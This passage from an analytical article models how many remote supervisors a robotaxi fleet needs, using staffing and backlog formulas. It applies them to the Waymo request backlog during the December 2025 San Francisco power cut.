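Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010) also allow for an uncertain request rate, but they look for the cheapest staffing level instead of one that meets a service target. Hong and colleagues describe this approach as a newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

In its simplest form, one more supervisor costs s per hour and saves p per hour whenever the load exceeds the staff. It pays to add supervisors until the expected saving equals the cost:

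p × P(load > m) = s, so P(load > m) = s/p.

Zoox told Senator Markey that it takes vehicles off the road when its supervisors are too busy, so for a robotaxi fleet, p could be the cost of withdrawing vehicles. In the example fleet, each missing supervisor means withdrawing about 30 vehicles. If each withdrawn vehicle costs the fleet a third of a supervisor's hourly cost for every hour it is off the road, p is ten times s, and costs are lowest when the load exceeds the staff 10% of the time. If the load averages 50 and the request rate varies by 30%, the load has a standard deviation of 15. The cheapest staff is then 50 + 1.28 × 15, or about 70, compared with 89 for a 1% delay probability.

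This simple version ignores Poisson variation, so it works best when uncertainty about the rate is larger than that variation. At a load of 50, rate uncertainty contributes a variance of 225 and Poisson variation contributes 50. Some requests would still wait briefly, even on days when 70 supervisors can keep up. The saving also depends on withdrawing vehicles before they need help. If the rate jumps while vehicles are carrying passengers, the operator still has to answer their requests.

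## Calculating what a mass stall demands

Suppose 500 vehicles in the example fleet, a third of the total, stop at the same instant and ask for help. The centre has 68 supervisors on duty, enough to answer 99% of independent requests without a wait. One such stall a year delays about 1,800 of the year's 13 million requests and raises the mean wait only from 0.07 to 0.13 seconds. These yearly figures don't show that some vehicles stand still for a quarter of an hour that day, so a planner has to follow the queue from the moment of the stall.

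### Working off the backlog

About 50 ordinary requests are already open when the stall begins, so the total jumps to 550. The 68 supervisors take one each, and 482 vehicles wait. With a handling time of two minutes, the supervisors finish 68/2 = 34 requests a minute. If they work in order of arrival, they reach the last stalled vehicle after 482/34 = 14.2 minutes.

The queue lasts much longer than that because 25 ordinary requests a minute keep joining the back of it. It shrinks by only 34 − 25 = 9 requests a minute, so it takes 482/9 = 54 minutes to clear. About 1,340 ordinary requests also wait during that time, and they account for almost three-quarters of the total waiting time.

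For K simultaneous extra requests, a normal load a, handling time h and m supervisors,

longest wait = (a + K − m) × h/m

duration of the backlog = (a + K − m) × h/(m − a).

Solving these for m gives the staff needed to keep the longest wait to w, or to clear the backlog within a time T:

m = (a + K)/(1 + w/h)

m = a + K/(1 + T/h)

Keeping the longest wait to ten minutes requires 92 supervisors (550/6 = 91.7, rounded up). Clearing the whole backlog in ten minutes requires 134 (50 + 500/6 = 133.3, rounded up).

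| Supervisors | Longest wait | Backlog lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 14 min | 54 min |
| 92 | 10 min | 22 min |
| 134 | 6 min | 10 min |
| 200 | 3.5 min | 5 min |
| 550 | none | none |

Chance has little effect on these results. With Poisson arrivals, exponential handling times and 68 supervisors, the longest wait has a standard deviation of about 0.6 minutes. The duration of the backlog varies more, with a standard deviation of about 6 minutes.

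Reserve staff who arrive late help vehicles other than the ones that stalled. If another 66 people log in after 15 minutes, the backlog clears after about 22 minutes instead of 54. The longest wait is still 14 minutes, because the original 68 have already reached all 500 stalled vehicles by the time the reserves log in.

### A stopped vehicle cannot stop again

The 54 minutes is an overestimate because the calculation uses the usual rate of 25 ordinary requests a minute. With 550 vehicles stopped, only 950 are still running. Each runs for 58 minutes on average between requests, so together they send 950/58 = 16.4 requests a minute.

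A spreadsheet can track the recovery with one row per minute. Each row subtracts the 34 requests that supervisors finish and adds new requests equal to one fifty-eighth of the vehicles still running. By this calculation, the backlog lasts about 37 minutes. The longest wait for the stalled vehicles is still 14 minutes, because it depends only on the vehicles ahead in the queue.

The size of the fleet also limits how bad a stall can get. If all 1,500 vehicles stop at once, the last one waits 42 minutes for one of the 68 supervisors. Keeping that wait to ten minutes would take 250 supervisors, and avoiding any wait would take 1,500. An operator therefore never needs more than one supervisor per vehicle, as long as each stopped vehicle needs only one person, but at that level it employs as many people as a fleet with drivers.

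When the whole fleet stalls and each supervisor covers R vehicles, the last vehicle waits (R − 1) × h. The example fleet has 22 vehicles per supervisor, so its last vehicle waits 21 × 2 = 42 minutes.

### When supervisors never catch up

At 25 requests a minute, 68 supervisors can keep up only if the mean handling time is below 68/25 = 2.72 minutes. Above that, ordinary requests alone take more time than the supervisors have, and the backlog from a stall never clears. The table shows what happens if handling slows when the stall begins and stays slow.

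| Handling time | Requests finished per minute | Longest wait among the 500 | Backlog if 25 requests a minute keep arriving | Backlog if stopped vehicles send no requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 34 | 14 min | 54 min | 37 min |
| 2.2 min | 31 | 16 min | 82 min | 49 min |
| 2.5 min | 27 | 18 min | 3.7 hours | 85 min |
| 2.7 min | 25.2 | 19 min | 43 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 3 min | 23 | 21 min | never clears | never clears |

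The wait for the original 500 rises in proportion to handling time, but the time it takes to clear the backlog rises much faster. A manager who watches only the first hour could easily miss how close the centre is to the point where the backlog would stop shrinking.

In a real fleet, the queue can't grow forever, because as more vehicles stop, fewer are left to call. With three-minute handling, it levels off when about 185 vehicles are stopped, and the wait stays at about five minutes per request. Allowing for the limited number of vehicles also moves the tipping point slightly, to a handling time of about 2.75 minutes.

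A stall can therefore outlast its cause. Suppose supervisors need two minutes per request on a normal day but three when the queue is long. The centre can run normally for months, then stay backlogged after one stall, even if the traffic lights come back on at once. The experiments with robots and drones gave mixed evidence on whether people slow down under load. But requests during a stall can need more time anyway, since a crowded junction with no working traffic lights probably takes longer to assess than a double-parked van.

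### Repeat requests and vehicles that block one another

In a power cut, a vehicle that gets past one dark junction soon reaches another. If a share q of all answered requests leads to another request for the same reason, each problem produces 1/(1 − q) requests on average. The supervisors can then keep up only if

m > λ × h/(1 − q).

With two-minute handling, 68 supervisors fall behind once the repeat share, q, exceeds 26%. The effects of slower handling and repeats multiply. The centre's total margin is 68/50 = 1.36, so it could manage a 15% increase in handling time or a 20% repeat share, but not both together (1.15 × 1.25 = 1.44).

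Repeat requests are less dangerous if only the stalled vehicles make them. If half of the answers to those vehicles lead to another request, the 500 vehicles make 1,000 requests in all. If ordinary requests keep arriving at their usual rate, the backlog still clears, but it takes 109 minutes instead of 54.

Blocking adds requests in proportion to the number of stopped vehicles, so it adds the most just after the stall. At that point, supervisors finish 34 requests a minute and the running vehicles send 16.4, so without blocking the backlog would shrink by 17.6 a minute. With 550 vehicles stopped, the backlog grows if each of them causes another request more often than once every 31 minutes. That rate seems easy to exceed on a busy street.

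However, some blocked vehicles don't add to the supervisors' work. A robotaxi stuck behind another may drive on as soon as the first one moves.

### Why an efficient centre recovers slowly

The staff needed for a stall grows in proportion to the number of vehicles involved. The square-root economy of scale doesn't apply, because the requests all come at once. Large centres are efficient because they keep proportionally less spare capacity, but they need that capacity to clear a backlog. The table applies the first two formulas to the three fleets whose staffing was calculated with Erlang C, assuming a third of each fleet stalls.

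| Vehicles | Supervisors | Stalled at once | Longest wait | Backlog lasts | Handling time at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12 | 50 | 7 min | 12 min | 4.8 min |
| 1,500 | 68 | 500 | 14 min | 54 min | 2.72 min |
| 15,000 | 555 | 5,000 | 18 min | 3 hours | 2.22 min |

On an ordinary day, all three centres delay at most about 1% of requests. But in the largest centre, an 11% increase in handling time is enough to prevent it from ever clearing a backlog. This is a reason, apart from fatigue, for the provisional 70% ceiling on utilisation. With the 715 supervisors that the ceiling requires, the largest centre would clear its backlog in about 45 minutes instead of three hours.

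The comparison assumes that a stall affects the same share of every fleet. If the company grows by expanding to other cities, a local power cut will stop a smaller share of its fleet, and the larger centre may have the advantage.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a supervisor to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company acknowledges that these requests formed a backlog and the delayed answers added to congestion.

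According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights were out from noon, but the cars had few problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Cars that had asked for confirmation waited at the junction until they got it, so none shortened the queue by giving up and driving on. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

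Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo had refused to give the commission such figures at a conference three weeks earlier. The company mostly repeated its earlier explanation of the backlog there, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

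Some accounts have reported the number of stops as the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) both refer to more than 1,500 robotaxis, but Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Each vehicle that entered the area made about 1.9 long stops on average.

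The 1,593 stops also don't show how many requests supervisors received. The count leaves out every request that ended within two minutes, and Waymo says the count includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on, in some cases presumably after advice. Staff or tow trucks had to retrieve most of the other cars, and a Waymo spokesman told KQED that there were 62 such retrievals.

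SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Suspension doesn't end the demand for help at once, because cars on their way to a depot still have to cross dark junctions. Waymo also let passengers finish trips already under way, its incident-response manager told a city hearing in March 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

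In one case, a robotaxi blocking an ambulance delayed it by 40 minutes, according to SFMTA. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 p.m., and at 5:55 p.m. they were still asking when someone would come. But the city heard mainly about the worst cases, so these times can't be used to estimate the average wait.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline in about five hours. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. On average, they kept one telephone line busy only about half the time, so they can't have overloaded the hotline on their own. Unless many other people were calling, the staff who should have answered were probably busy with something else. SFCTA reports that at the March hearing, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the surge in requests from vehicles.

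### What Waymo's staffing implies

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey of 17 February 2026 gives the same figures of about 70 supervisors on duty and 3,000 vehicles, and adds that the supervisors work in four centres. KQED reports that Waymo employs about 70 supervisors in total, but the total must be considerably larger because they work in shifts around the clock.

Both figures date from two months after the power cut. In December the fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles, according to World Auto Forum's *California examines incidents of stalled Waymo robotaxis after San Francisco power outage*. Waymo has not published how many people were on duty that evening, but if there were also 70, each had about 36 vehicles, compared with 43 in February.

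Few other ratios are public. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress (2026), a secondary source that gives few details. If the whole fleet stalled at once and each request took two minutes, the last vehicle would wait 4 minutes at the earlier Chinese ratio and 84 minutes at Waymo's. If each request took 20 seconds, Waymo's last vehicle would wait 14 minutes. The Waymo figures are based on its whole fleet, although some vehicles are always parked.

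Tesla's service in San Francisco had the maximum of one person per vehicle, because each car had a human driver. Tesla (2026) told the regulator that the power cut did not affect its cars and that they completed all rides. This is a competitor's claim, and it is little evidence of how a driverless Tesla would have performed.

The power cut affected 829 of Waymo's roughly 2,500 vehicles, or a third, which is about the same share as the stall in the example. Suppose 70 supervisors were on duty, requests from elsewhere kept 35 of them busy, and each of the 829 vehicles sent one request at the same moment. The backlog formulas then give the following results.

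| Handling time | Longest wait | Backlog lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 4 min | 8 min |
| 2 minutes | 23 min | 45 min |
| 5 minutes | 57 min | 1 hour 53 min |

These assumptions exaggerate the initial surge, since the 829 vehicles were not all in the area at once. Even so, at 20 seconds per answer, the centre would have cleared it in eight minutes. Waymo says answers normally take only seconds, yet requests began to overload the centre at about 5 p.m. and the city received most of its reports more than an hour later. Answers probably took much longer than usual, vehicles sent repeated requests, or both, since a single simultaneous round of quick requests doesn't fit this evidence.

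The 7,000 crossings averaged 10.6 a minute over the 11 hours from noon. If every crossing had required a two-minute answer, they would have occupied an average of 21 supervisors, fewer than the 35 assumed to be free. Judged by this average, the centre would also have appeared to have spare capacity.

Those 35 people would have been overloaded by more than 17.5 requests a minute if each answer took two minutes, or more than 105 a minute if each took 20 seconds. The first rate is less than twice the average rate of crossings, and a busy evening could easily produce it. The second is ten times the average and would be hard to reach without many repeat requests. The calculation can't show whether the staff were overloaded, because the 7,000 includes only successful crossings and a car may ask more than once at the same junction.

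Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that the cars met more dark junctions as the blackout continued into the evening and asked for more checks, which gradually overloaded the system, according to The Voice of San Francisco. His account is consistent with a rising request rate, which resembles a burst more than a batch. A planner can model this with the same minute-by-minute spreadsheet by adding the extra requests in the rows where they arrive instead of all in the first.

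Waymo has since changed its software so that it can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for help. In the example fleet, halving the surge from 500 requests to 250 shortens the longest wait from 14 minutes to 7. Getting the same reduction by adding staff would take 125 supervisors instead of 68.

### Stops that more supervisors would not have prevented

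Adding supervisors can't fix every cause of a mass stall. The San Francisco power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios, and a car without a connection can't send a request or receive an answer. Public records don't show how many of the 1,593 stops were caused by lost connections, but Waymo attributes the longer response times to the volume of requests.

Several companies' vehicles stop when they lose their network connection, but Zoox told Markey that its robotaxis can operate fully without remote supervisors. The same network failure could stop one company's fleet but not another's.

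Lost connections can still create work for supervisors later. If the example fleet loses its network for 20 minutes and its vehicles keep driving until they need help, about 420 new requests pile up on top of the 50 already open. After the network returns, the last of these vehicles waits another 12 minutes for one of the 68 supervisors. Extra staff could shorten that wait, but not the time lost during the outage. If every vehicle instead stops as soon as it loses its connection and needs a supervisor to restart, all 1,500 vehicles in the fleet will need help when the network returns.

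Gridlock also limits how much adding supervisors helps. A supervisor may approve a crossing within seconds, but the car still can't move if other traffic fills the junction. By the time the road clears, the approval may be out of date and the car may send another request. Supervisors then handle more requests without releasing more vehicles, which raises the share of repeat requests in the calculation.

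Some stalled cars need a person on the spot. KQED reports that Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle. Roadside crews and tow trucks handled the 62 retrievals during the power cut. An operator has to calculate this work separately, with handling times that include travel through the same traffic.

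These causes can be hard to tell apart afterwards, as an earlier incident shows. On 8 June 2025, when San Francisco had activated its emergency operations centre, 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. The agency doesn't say how many vehicles had stopped or whether they were waiting for a supervisor, so we can't count the incident as a case of running out of supervisors.

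### The numbers still missing

To check the calculation against the December power cut, an outsider would need the number of confirmation requests in each minute, the time supervisors spent on each request, and the number of supervisors on duty. Waymo has published none of these, nor has it said how much of their time supervisors spent on other cities, how often the same car sent repeat requests, or how long the stops lasted.

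The number of vehicles stopped at once depends on how long the stops lasted. If all 1,593 stops fell within three hours and lasted the minimum of two minutes, Little's law gives an average of 18 vehicles stopped at any moment. If they lasted 15 minutes on average, it would be 133. The regulator receives more detailed reports, but SFMTA complains that Waymo's confidentiality claims keep the city from seeing how long the stops lasted and where they happened.

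Waymo probably has most of this information. In its letter to Markey, it says it tracks how often requests come in by city and time of day to plan staffing, measures how long supervisors take to handle them, and can deploy more supervisors when needed. At the March hearing, however, its representatives would not give the ratio of supervisors to vehicles or say when capacity would increase, according to SFCTA. They also had no figure for the extra staff hired to handle surges.

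Knowing the handling time during the power cut would narrow the estimate more than any other missing number. If other cities again keep 35 supervisors busy and all 829 vehicles ask for help at once, answering each vehicle within two minutes takes 124 supervisors if a request takes 20 seconds to handle, and 432 if it takes two minutes.
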